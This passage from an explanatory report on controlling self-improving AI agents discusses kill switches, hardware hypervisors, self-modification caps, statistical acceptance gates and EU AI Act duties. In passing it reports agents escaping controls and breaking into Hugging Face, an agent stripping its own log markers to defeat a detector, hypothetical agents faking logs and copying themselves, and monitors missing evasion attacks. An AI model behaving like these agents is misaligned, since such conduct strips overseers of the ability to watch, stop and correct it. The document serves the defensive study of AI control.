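*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) combines several of these cuts in one hardware design. It is a hypervisor, a system that runs other software in isolation and controls what that software can reach. An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the software it confines, and traces of its activity can leak through shared parts such as caches. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and memory. No wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model can't read or alter the hypervisor even if it finds a flaw in its own software.

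The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, inspect and change their memory, run them one step at a time or cut their power. To use a disk, a network connection or a graphics chip, the model leaves a request in shared memory. The hypervisor reads the request and either carries it out or refuses it.

Guillotine also prevents the model from creating new machine code while it runs, which Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to runaway self-improvement. This would probably not stop the kinds of self-modification common today, such as rewriting prompts or Python scripts, because a processor treats both as data rather than machine code.

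The system has six levels of isolation:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its permitted channels, and the hypervisor watches them |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more |
| Severed | The model loses all outside channels, but its cores stay on so that people can examine its memory |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
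| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

Seven administrators control the level. Any three of them can tighten it, but loosening it takes five. A model would therefore have to persuade five administrators to loosen the level. It would also have to persuade five to prevent a tightening, because any three could still order one. The drawback is that any three administrators can shut the system down by mistake or out of malice. The hypervisor's software can tighten the level by itself but can never loosen it.

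The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, much as an agent halts when its permission expires. The system also goes offline if the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks. Because the design fails closed, a minor fault such as a loose cable could shut the system down.

Guillotine meets Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor better than most software can. The model can't reach it, every request has to pass through it, and Mickens and colleagues want it to be simple enough for a mathematical proof of correctness. But it is only a proposed design, and it would need new processors. It also relies on a separate detector to recognise misbehaviour, and doesn't specify which one. Guillotine machines refuse connections from one another so that models can't work together to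 improve themselves, a rule that may be hard to keep for a large model that has to run across many machines.

### Microsoft's toolkit: a switch in software

Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents, by contrast, runs on ordinary computers. In its *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, an operator or a program stops an agent with a single command that gives the agent's name, its session and one of six reasons: a change in behaviour, too many requests, an attempt to exceed its privileges, a person's decision, or either of two kinds of timeout. The toolkit records every kill, so an investigator can search for all the agents stopped for the same reason.

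An automatic trigger can pull the switch too. The toolkit sorts agents and functions into four rings, from ring 0 for the core of the system to ring 3 for untrusted agents. A detector compares an agent's rate of calls with its normal rate and multiplies the result by the number of rings it is trying to cross:

score = (current rate / normal rate) × rings crossed (at least 1)

A score of 10 or more trips a circuit breaker, which marks the agent as blocked until an operator resets the breaker. Suppose the billing agent is in ring 3 and makes calls at four times its normal rate. If the calls stay within its own ring, the score is 4 and the breaker does not trip. If they go to ring 0, the score is 4 × 3 = 12 and the breaker trips. An agent that probed ring 0 at half its normal rate would score 1.5, which counts as normal, although a separate check should refuse those calls.

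The toolkit's rate limits also cap the damage an agent can do before a stop takes effect. By default, an agent in ring 3 may make 10 requests in a burst and then 5 a second. Before a 60-second permission expires, it can make at most 10 + 5 × 60 = 310 requests. An agent in ring 2, the standard ring, could make up to 40 + 20 × 60 = 1,240.

When the switch stops an agent partway through a multi-step job, the toolkit rolls back the unfinished steps. In the tutorial's example, the switch stops an agent while it is proposing a code change, running tests and deploying the result, and the toolkit marks all three steps as undone. The program that calls the switch has to list these steps, and the toolkit does not roll back any step missing from the list. A paid edition can hand the work to a substitute agent instead.

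The switch's security depends on how it is installed. In the tutorial, the switch is an ordinary object in a Python program. If that program also runs the agent, a self-modification could alter or remove the switch, much as agent 114 removed its log markers. The example commands also identify an agent only by its name and session, not by its operating system process. Before relying on the switch, an operator should check that it ends the agent's program and everything the program has started.

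### Copies the switch cannot reach

Sceptics object that a kill switch assumes the operator knows where the agent is. Scribner writes that there is no actual red button for AI, because powerful systems run across many computers. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the places where one could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

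In one example, a mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations and creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what to revoke. It also sends the company false logs, and the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

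The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download them and run the model on a machine that doesn't check for permissions, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and order the shutdown.

The objection is weaker for an agent that stays where its operator put it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a global shutdown would be "almost impossible" but that a local one is probably technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks local shutdowns could have been enough for the incidents so far. An operator can also make it harder in advance for an agent to copy itself elsewhere by letting it connect only to addresses on a fixed list. If the billing agent uses a hosted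 model, a stolen copy of its harness is of little use without a key to that model.

### Stopping can do harm too

Suppose the billing agent is refunding 400 customers when the operator stops it. It has sent 250 refunds but recorded only 200 in the accounts. If someone uses the accounts to resume the job, 50 customers will be refunded twice.

Rollback can fix some of this. A program outside the agent can record each refund before it goes out and again when it has succeeded, so that an investigator can see which ones may not have gone through. Each refund can also carry a unique number that the bank refuses to process twice. But an undo step may fail if the operator has already revoked the credentials it needs, so the undo steps should run under separate credentials that the agent never holds.

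Other services can't simply stop. If an agent schedules operations in a hospital, switching it off without a replacement could harm patients. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch should be a set of actions that can stop, isolate or "safely degrade" a system. For instance, the hospital's agent could still display appointments but no longer change them, while staff take over the scheduling.

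An operator can also replace a self-improving agent with an earlier version. This works if a recent self-modification introduced the fault and the operator kept the earlier version where the agent couldn't access it. It doesn't help if the fault predates every saved version or lies in the underlying model.

### The people who have to decide

A switch is also useless if nobody uses it. Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide whether to use it before they have all the information. Vermeer adds that a shutdown costs a company money and gives its competitors an advantage, so companies have an incentive not to use a switch even where one is easy to build.

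Often, an attack will raise no alarm, so nobody will know to consider using the kill switch, however fast it is. Scribner cites tests by Anthropic with 40 simulated attacks designed to evade its monitoring. In ten attempts at each, the monitors missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

OpenAI has tried to deal with hesitation by requiring staff to pause the agent after the most severe alerts unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule is part of an overhaul of its procedures after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In the longer term, it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

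Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent. With a 60-second permission, the agent could run for up to 31 minutes after the alarm, 30 of them spent waiting for the human decision. Cutting the permission to 10 seconds would save only 50 seconds. An operator could gain more by pausing the agent automatically and having people decide whether to let it continue, though a high false-alarm rate would cause many needless pauses.

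### Several switches, and practice in using them

Any one shutoff method can fail, so the usual advice is to have several. Suppose the operator can end the agent's process, revoke its credentials or block its network connection, and each method fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If one administrator account controls all three switches, and there is a 2% chance the agent has gained access to it, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is about twenty times as high. Adding a fourth switch under the same account would barely reduce that chance. It would be better to move one of the existing three to a different account on a different machine, with a different person in charge.

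Colgan and colleagues go further and warn that a capable system could deceive the people who watch it, persuade those who would order a shutdown and compromise the computers that would carry it out. Failures that look unrelated may then have a single cause. Independent switches therefore protect much better against faults and drift than against an agent working to undermine its controls.

Drills can show whether the switches work. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the emergency shutdown systems that refineries and chemical plants have long relied on. They suggest questions that an operator could rehearse: where the trouble is coming from, which cut would end it with the least disruption, who controls that cut and how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. Simulated kills, such as the 30 in the tests of GuardrailLoop, a prototype that limits self-modification,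 can exercise the software, but they can't show whether the engineer on call knows the cloud provider's emergency number.

A successful drill doesn't stay valid for long when an agent can modify itself. A later self-modification may add a background task or a new connection that the old procedure misses, so the operator should repeat at least the technical part of the drill after any change to tools or code. The drill should also include a restart, which has to use a version that the agent could never write to. Restarting from the agent's own folder would bring back the self-modification that caused the trouble.

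## Limiting how often an agent changes itself: GuardrailLoop and the arithmetic of repeated risk

Limits on self-modification keep an agent's rate of change within what people and tests can handle. Only if changes are fairly rare can operators repeat a stop drill after every change to the agent's tools, read code changes, approve new baselines and trace a fault to the version that caused it. Limits also matter because even a gate with a low error rate will produce some errors over enough decisions.

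### Four kinds of cap

A cap can limit the number, size, cost or speed of self-modifications. For the billing agent, the four might look like this:

| Cap | Example | Main purpose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Two changes a night | A reviewer has time to read each one | Two large changes can do more than twenty small ones |
| Size | One file and 50 lines per change | People can tell which edit had which effect | One line can switch off a log |
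| Cost | $20 a night for proposing and testing changes | The agent gets fewer attempts at passing the gate | A cheap change can still be a bad one |
| Speed | A week between changes | Slow effects have time to appear | A bad change stays in force during the wait |

The wait between changes should be longer than the monitor needs to detect a problem. In the earlier example, the cumulative sum raised its alarm on the sixth night after the change. An agent that changed itself every night would have made five more changes by then, so the engineer would have to investigate six changes instead of one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts how often it uses each of a few strategy hints after every round, but edits its harness only once every K rounds.

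Changing one thing at a time also makes effects easier to trace. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that divides the harness into components, changes one of them per step, and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. Any difference in the results should then come from that change or from chance.

Most research systems cap edits to improve performance rather than safety. *SkillOpt* (2026), which describes a system for revising an agent's written skills, warns that unlimited rewrites can erase useful rules, add incompatible instructions or fit the skill to a single failure. Its system ranks proposed edits and applies only the top few. *RRSI* (2026) limits how many mechanisms may change in response to one round of feedback. According to the survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), RRSI lowers this limit as the run goes on and accepts changes that make the agent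 more expensive to run only if better results justify the expense.

*DUET* (2026) describes a system that improves a problem-solving agent and its grader in turn, and limits the number of edits in each update. The limit starts at four and falls to two along a cosine curve. Over ten updates it would be 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, except that the first update is exempt. An update that exceeds the limit gets one retry, and DUET then rejects it only if it still contains more than twice the permitted number of edits, so eight edits can pass under a limit of four. In prompts, DUET counts each unbroken stretch of changed text as one edit, so rewriting an entire prompt could count as a single edit. This way of counting is fine for DUET's purpose but would make a poor safety limit.

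Cost caps are simpler to enforce because the harness can meter spending. *Infinity Machine* describes a cap that ends a run at the next model call after the cost reaches the limit, so a run can overshoot by one call. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a self-improvement loop repeats every stage in every round, which multiplies the cost of each stage by the number of rounds. It describes when to stop as an open question.

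### GuardrailLoop: choosing from a fixed catalogue

Ma and Wu (2026) tested a much stricter arrangement in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*. Their prototype, GuardrailLoop, manages the training of a simulated robot that folds shirts. In each round, GuardrailLoop chooses tasks, prepares data, trains the robot, evaluates it, decides whether to stop, and then may change its own training setup.

Before the run, a person sets the policy: the goal, the target score, the computing budget, the maximum number of rounds, the permitted tasks, the evaluation set and the conditions for release. The system stores a hash of the policy and another of the evaluation set, and checks both before every stage. If either has changed, the run stops.

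The agent can change seven numerical settings, such as the share of synthetic data or the amount of extra practice on failed tasks, and can switch on a self-check. It can change the numbers only by picking a "feature" from a fixed catalogue and giving its reasons. Ordinary code then looks up how far that feature moves each setting and keeps the result within a fixed range. The agent may add at most two features per round and one during an idle period. It may also suggest creating new agents, but the system only records these suggestions and doesn't act on them.

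The system checks the budget at every recorded step, and the check includes unfinished work. Before training continues, the system sets aside enough for the next evaluation:

permitted steps = (budget − spent so far − cost of evaluation) / cost per step, rounded down

Suppose the budget is 20 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics chip). A full round of training takes 16 and its evaluation 0.2, which leaves 3.8. After reserving 0.2 for another evaluation, the system has enough for three more training steps at 1 GPU-hour each. The total is 19.4, the average that Ma and Wu report for this budget. Without the reserve, the agent could use the whole budget on training and be unable to check whether the training had worked.

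### What the tests found

Ma and Wu ran the system with 50 random starting points in each of four conditions. The target was a success rate of 95%, and the budget was 160 GPU-hours.

| When the agent could add features | Runs that reached the target | Average GPU-hours | True success rate of the chosen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In rounds and when idle | 50 of 50 | 103 | 95.8% |
| In rounds only | 50 of 50 | 103 | 95.8% |
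| When idle only | 0 of 50 | 160 | 83.2% |
| Never | 0 of 50 | 160 | 83.2% |

In this simulation, therefore, a tightly capped agent could still improve a good deal. At 16.2 GPU-hours a round, 103 hours is six or seven rounds, so the agent added at most about 14 features in total, few enough for one person to read them all. But Ma and Wu had calibrated the simulator so that these features could reach the target. They also didn't vary the limit of two, so the study doesn't show whether one or five would have been better.

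They then tried to break the system's guarantees:

| Test | Passed | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | 30 of 30 | The run stops without recording another training step and resumes only after an explicit command |
| File integrity | 80 of 80 | The run stops after any of 70 corruptions, and recovers from 10 half-written final log entries |
| Forbidden outputs | 176 of 176 | The system blocks attempts to write policy fields or exceed the caps |
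| Changed hardware | 40 of 40 | Spending stays within the budget when the number of chips or the step length changes |
| Crash, final outcome | 240 of 240 | The restarted run reaches the same result as an uninterrupted one |
| Crash, full trace | 210 of 240 | The restarted run also takes the same steps |

In the 30 runs that failed the last test, the crash came after the planner had answered but before the system had saved the answer, so the system queried the planner again after restarting. This did no damage because the planner was a fixed table of rules that always gives the same answer. A language model might well answer differently the second time. An agent that could cause crashes could then get around a cap on proposals, because each crash at the right moment would give it another, uncounted try.

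The study has other limits that are just as important. All its evidence comes from one deterministic simulator, with simulated computing costs and no language model. The log is a hash chain without a signature or an outside anchor, so a program with full access to it could erase the record of old features to make room for new ones. Ma and Wu warn against "safety theater", in which people mistake simulator results for safety in real use.

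### A small error rate, many times over

If a gate accepts 1% of unsafe proposals and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts none of n unsafe proposals is 0.99^n.

| Unsafe proposals | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The gate would need an error rate of about 0.05%, a twentieth of its current rate, to have a 95% chance of stopping all 100.

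A cap on speed makes unsafe proposals arrive more slowly, though it doesn't change these odds. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, an agent that makes two proposals a night takes 500 nights to submit 100 unsafe ones, while an agent that makes 200 a night takes five. In the first case the operator has more than a year to notice that something is wrong and improve the gate.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they all come from one blind spot, many runs will have no mistakes and a few will have several, though the average stays at one in 100. An agent that learns from its rejections could succeed much more often than one time in 100, because it would keep repeating whatever had worked.

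### Spending an error budget

An operator can also fix the total risk and divide it among the decisions. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a gate that does this. If the total allowance is δ, attempt number k may use

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets an allowance of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts follow, because 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + … approaches 1. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is therefore at most 5%, provided each test is valid, even if the attempts depend on one another.

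The gate must reserve the allowance before it checks any results, and failed or interrupted attempts must count against it. A restart must not reset the counter. This rule would close the gap left by GuardrailLoop's repeated planner calls.

In one experiment, the system had to choose settings for a program that computes integrals. Wu and colleagues ran it 2,000 times for 40 rounds each and compared four gates:

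| Gate | Runs that accepted a non-improvement | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen with eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a full test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a full test with the shrinking allowance | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Here the full test had already removed all the errors, so the shrinking allowance had drawbacks without reducing errors further. In four artificial settings the allowance did help, with 0.15% to 0.20% of runs accepting a non-improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the fixed 5% test. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented involved accepting changes that had no effect, and final scores were lower because the gate also rejected more good changes.

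A smaller error allowance requires stronger evidence, so the test rejects more good changes. In these settings, it had a 28.7% chance of accepting a modest improvement at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level left for the tenth attempt. Capping the number of attempts eases this problem. An operator who permits ten attempts can give each one an allowance of 0.5%, about eleven times what the tenth gets under the open-ended schedule.

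In a short run with a real image classifier, the first change raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the development data and by 11.9 on fresh draws from a separate set of images, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development data, but the gain disappeared on the separate set, so the gate rejected it. Each decision took 25,000 comparisons, which is easy for an image classifier but impractical for an agent whose every test takes an hour of programming. Sengupta built a version of this gate into a self-improving coding agent but left it out of the live programming runs because it took too long.

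### A ceiling on useful changes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep total risk bounded forever and still let the agent improve forever. Let δ_n be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and TPR_n (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts it if it is safe. The two conditions are

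- δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + … is finite, and
- TPR_1 + TPR_2 + TPR_3 + … is infinite.

The first condition leaves a real chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, and the second means that it keeps accepting useful changes indefinitely. A gate can meet the first by rejecting every change and the second by accepting every change.

Scrivens proves that a gate cannot meet both conditions if it sorts changes by measured features, safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features, and the error rate falls as a power of n, such as 1/n². The allowance δ/(k(k + 1)) falls in this way. The acceptance rate for good changes is limited by the error rate through an inequality of the form TPR_n ≤ C × δ_n^β, with β below 1, so an error rate that shrinks this quickly forces the acceptance rate down too. The proof does not cover error rates that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, and some of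 those may allow both conditions to be met.

A second result needs no infinite future. Over N steps with a total error allowance of B, the most that such a gate can achieve is

U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe changes, in standard deviations, is d. Scrivens's main example uses d = 1.

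U is a sum of acceptance rates, which is easiest to read as a count if there are N safe and N unsafe proposals. With N = 100 and B = 1, the gate can wrongly accept at most 1% of the unsafe proposals, so its cut-off must be 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. That is 1.33 standard deviations above the average for safe proposals, and only 9.2% of them score that high. The gate therefore accepts about nine of the 100 safe proposals and, on average, one unsafe one.

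The middle column of results below gives Scrivens's figures. The other two use the same formula for gates that are worse and better at distinguishing the two kinds of change.

| N | Permitted error rate | Useful changes, d = 0.1 | Useful changes, d = 1 | Useful changes, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.3 | 9.2 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 33 | 2,360 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.6 | 87 | 39,800 |

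At d = 1, increasing the number of proposals a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, yields fewer than three times as many useful changes. B = 1 is not cautious, because with 100 unsafe proposals it is the same as the earlier 1% gate, which has only a 37% chance of blocking them all.

How discouraging this is depends almost entirely on d. Scrivens cites measurements between 0.059 and 0.091 on three physical control systems, which would make such a gate nearly worthless. More testing can raise d if safe and unsafe changes overlap only because the tests are noisy. In that case, averaging nine independent runs makes each curve a third as wide and raises d from 1 to 3. Repeating the tests doesn't help if the overlap exists because no test exercises the dangerous behaviour. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution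 for Agent Harnesses*. They conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far an agent can reliably improve itself.

The theory also assumes that changes vary continuously, as weights do. Most self-modifications today are edits to text and code, and Scrivens says the result may not apply directly to them. The result also doesn't apply when designers restrict changes in advance so that safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap, which GuardrailLoop's catalogue attempts in a simple way. Scrivens accepts that an ordinary gate may be good enough for an agent that will make fewer than about 100 proposals.

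### A size limit with a proof behind it

A gate can escape the ceiling by accepting only changes it can prove safe. It then accepts no unsafe changes at all, so there is no error rate to ration. Scrivens's example is a limit on size. Suppose a robot's present controller always keeps it at least 10 cm from any obstacle, and a mathematical bound guarantees that changing the controller's parameters by one unit moves the robot's path by at most 4 cm. Any change smaller than 10/4 = 2.5 units must be safe. In general the permitted distance is

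r = m / L

where m is the safety margin and L the most that one unit of change can do.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 changes inside the permitted distance were safe, and the gate would have accepted about 35% of the safe changes. This is limited evidence, because "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error on ordinary text, stayed below twice its starting value. The guarantee also depends on an estimate of L, which Scrivens made from samples and multiplied by five. Even outside the permitted distance, only eight of 100 changes were unsafe.

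For larger models the provable region is tiny. It is 2.3 training steps wide under a formally derived bound for a model the size of Qwen-7B (about seven billion parameters). After that, somebody has to establish the new version's safety margin before the gate can approve more changes. Nobody has a comparable L for an agent that edits its own prompts, because a very small edit, such as changing "never" to "always", can reverse an instruction.

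### What bounded tests can promise

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) combine a test with a different kind of size limit to address overfitting. An agent that keeps adding flexibility to its model can fit its data better at every step without learning anything. For example, a rule that sorts points on a line by the sign of a degree-99 polynomial can match any labels on 100 points, including random ones.

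Their two-gate rule accepts a change only if

- the error on validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, and
- the new model stays within a family whose flexibility (its capacity) is below a fixed cap.

Here ε is the most a measured error can differ from the true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. If ε = 0.03 and τ = 0.02, the measured error must fall by 0.08, say from 0.30 to 0.22. The true error was then at least 0.27 before and is at most 0.25 now, so it has fallen by at least 0.02.

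The required gain also limits the number of changes, so the operator doesn't have to set a separate cap. If the agent starts with a true error of 0.30 and the best model in the family has 0.10, a required gain of 0.02 means the gate can accept at most (0.30 − 0.10)/0.02 = 10 changes.

The guarantee assumes that all data come independently from one unchanging source, that the operator fixes the capacity cap before seeing the validation data, and that the agent cannot alter the gate. It also needs a lot of data. Up to a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/p))/n), where K is the capacity cap, n is the number of validation examples and p is the accepted chance of failure. With K = 100 and p = 5%, reaching ε = 0.03 takes about 114,000 examples, far more than the fifty old bugs the billing agent has. It is also unclear how to calculate the capacity of an agent that can write any program.

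The proof in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate is perfect assumes that programs may run for any length of time and that a proposal's behaviour can depend on the gate's decision. The proof no longer applies if limits on the agent rule out either assumption. Making the gate random or hiding it doesn't remove the flaw.

If the operator limits the number of proposals, the time for producing each one and the time for testing it, however, the gate can run every proposal to the time limit and pick one that scores higher. A proposal that first computes the gate's verdict will run out of time, because the gate takes longer to run than the proposal is allowed.

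This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, so repeated changes can satisfy it while making the agent worse in ways that score doesn't measure. Suppose the billing agent's test has ten bugs and a limit of one hour per bug. The original agent fixes all ten but takes two hours on each.

| Version | Fixed within an hour (the score) | Fixed, but too slowly to count | Fixed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
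| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each change raises the score by one but leaves the agent unable to fix one bug it used to fix. The agent isn't deceiving anyone, and a gate that measured the one-hour score perfectly would approve all five changes. The paper proposes occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. Allowing fewer changes between those longer tests limits how much ability the agent can lose unnoticed.

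### One change can be enough, and small changes add up

Capping the number of modifications doesn't help when a single change does the damage. Agent 114 defeated its detector after two modifications, which any reasonable cap would have allowed. A size limit might not have caught it either, since changing a log format takes only a few lines. The number of lines or files changed is a poor measure of what a change can do, so caps have to be combined with a trust boundary that prevents the agent from making the most dangerous changes.

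Small changes can also add up to a large loss. A gate that tolerates a drop of 0.03 in the score, as the Infinity Machine's does, could let ten successive changes lower the score by 0.30. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control their error rate. Policies with error-rate control limited the decline and still approved most of the useful changes. A cap on the number of changes only slows bio-creep, and comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the latest one would be a better defence.

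Changes that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank's assistant. One change adds Bob to the group of people who may use the listed accounts, and another adds an account to the list. Either change is fine alone, but together they give Bob access to that account.

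To find out how often this happens, they let an agent based on the model Qwen3-32B develop changes to its memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. They then tested pairs of changes to different components, keeping only pairs in which each change was safe and useful by itself. In a simulated bank, 22 of 157 pairs (14%) led to unsafe behaviour. On a much broader set of tasks, 19 of 1,243 did (1.5%). They also found 18 sets of three changes that were unsafe together although every pair among them was safe. A gate that tests each change on the current agent could catch some of these combinations, but only if the test happens to use all the changes involved.

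With n changes in each of three components, there are 3n² + n³ combinations that draw on at least two components. This growth is a good argument for limiting how many changes an agent keeps.

| Changes kept per component | Combinations to check |
|---|---|
| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 9,200 |

Keeping half as many changes cuts the checking by a factor of about seven. Keeping fewer might also have helped the agent in the Self-Healing Harness study whose advantage disappeared as its approved rules accumulated. The alternative is to check combinations of changes only when the agent is about to use them. A monitor that did this had to check 20% to 34% of candidate actions and left at most 1.3% of the combinations unsafe.

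### What a slower pace costs

A developer that limits how often its agents change themselves may fall behind one that doesn't. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days, and with a limit of two attempts a day it would have needed seven weeks. The gap could grow if a rival's agents improve themselves in the meantime and also become better at improving themselves.

How much a cap slows development depends on whether it counts attempted or accepted changes. AIDE² kept only seven of its 99 rewrites, so a cap of one accepted change a day would hardly have slowed it. But such a cap also protects less than a cap on attempts, because each unsafe proposal is another chance for the gate to wrongly approve it.

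A slower loop can also produce a better agent. In the integration experiment by Wu and colleagues, the strict gate used nine times as many comparisons as the quick screen and ended with a slightly better score. The gated agent at Tencent finished well ahead of the one that kept every skill. Some of the changes a fast loop accepts are useless or harmful, and a developer loses nothing by rejecting them. But when a gate rejects real improvements, as the shrinking allowance did in the artificial settings, the slower loop may not do better.

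### Human approval as a limit

A limit that applies to everyone could answer the objection that rivals won't slow down too. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed a set of such limits, called "red lines." IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* compares the task to the coordination that helped prevent nuclear war. One red line rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly agree and take part. It also covers AI systems that create new systems of similar or greater ability.

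The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day and that the officials were enthusiastic.

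Requiring human approval is attractive in theory because the impossibility proof in *The Self-Improvement Problem* applies only to automatic gates. But even with tests to help them, the graduate students in the study by Yi and colleagues misjudged about 15% of the proposed changes, so human approval works best when added to an automatic gate.

It is also unclear what counts as approval. A company could approve a self-improvement loop once and let it run for a month, or it could approve every change. Approving every change is much closer to the purpose of the red line, but it is only practical if the number of changes is capped. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing two changes a night takes half an hour, but reviewing 200 takes 50 hours, and a reviewer with that many will soon be approving them unread.

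It is also unclear what counts as improvement. Read literally, the red line would cover a coding agent that writes itself a note about where the test files are, and few people would want to approve every such note. GuardrailLoop suggests a compromise in which people review a catalogue of changes beforehand and the agent picks from it freely, within its caps. Any other change needs a person's approval. The drawback is that the agent can improve on its own only in ways somebody has already thought of.

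## What the law requires: stop controls, event logs and changes approved in advance

Operators are mostly free to decide whether their agents have any of these safeguards, but some laws require them for particular products. A few of these laws already cover software that keeps changing after it is sold. Like GuardrailLoop's catalogue, they let the developer describe the permitted changes in advance and then make them without new approval.

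Even where the rules below require a log or an off switch, most don't require one that a self-improving agent can't defeat.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as choosing job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that fixes bugs in billing software is probably not high-risk, but it would become high-risk if the company also let it score customers' creditworthiness.

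The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

**Logs.** Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which a system may become dangerous or undergo a "substantial modification", and help them monitor it in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the one that uses it) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If a fault comes to light a year after the self-modification that caused it, the record of that change may be gone.

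Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, or the recorder to sit outside the system. A log written by the agent's own code, like the one that agent 114 stripped of its markers, could therefore satisfy the wording. Article 15 does require protection against attempts to alter a system's behaviour, but it refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which hardly covers the agent itself. A regulator could still object under Article 9, which obliges providers to deal with foreseeable risks, because the experiments of the past two years make it hard to call tampering by the agent itself unforeseeable.

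Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider builds this in where that is technically feasible, or tells the deployer what to set up. Halting in a safe state requires more than an off switch. Cutting off the billing agent after it has sent 250 refunds but recorded only 200 would probably not meet the requirement.

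A stop button that the system ignores would not meet Article 14, since the overseer couldn't interrupt anything with it. But the article doesn't require the button to be out-of-band, or anyone to test it on a system that resists being stopped. Technical standards could add such details.

If a system keeps learning, Article 15 requires its provider to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later learning. A credit-scoring system can easily develop such a loop, because it receives no data on whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

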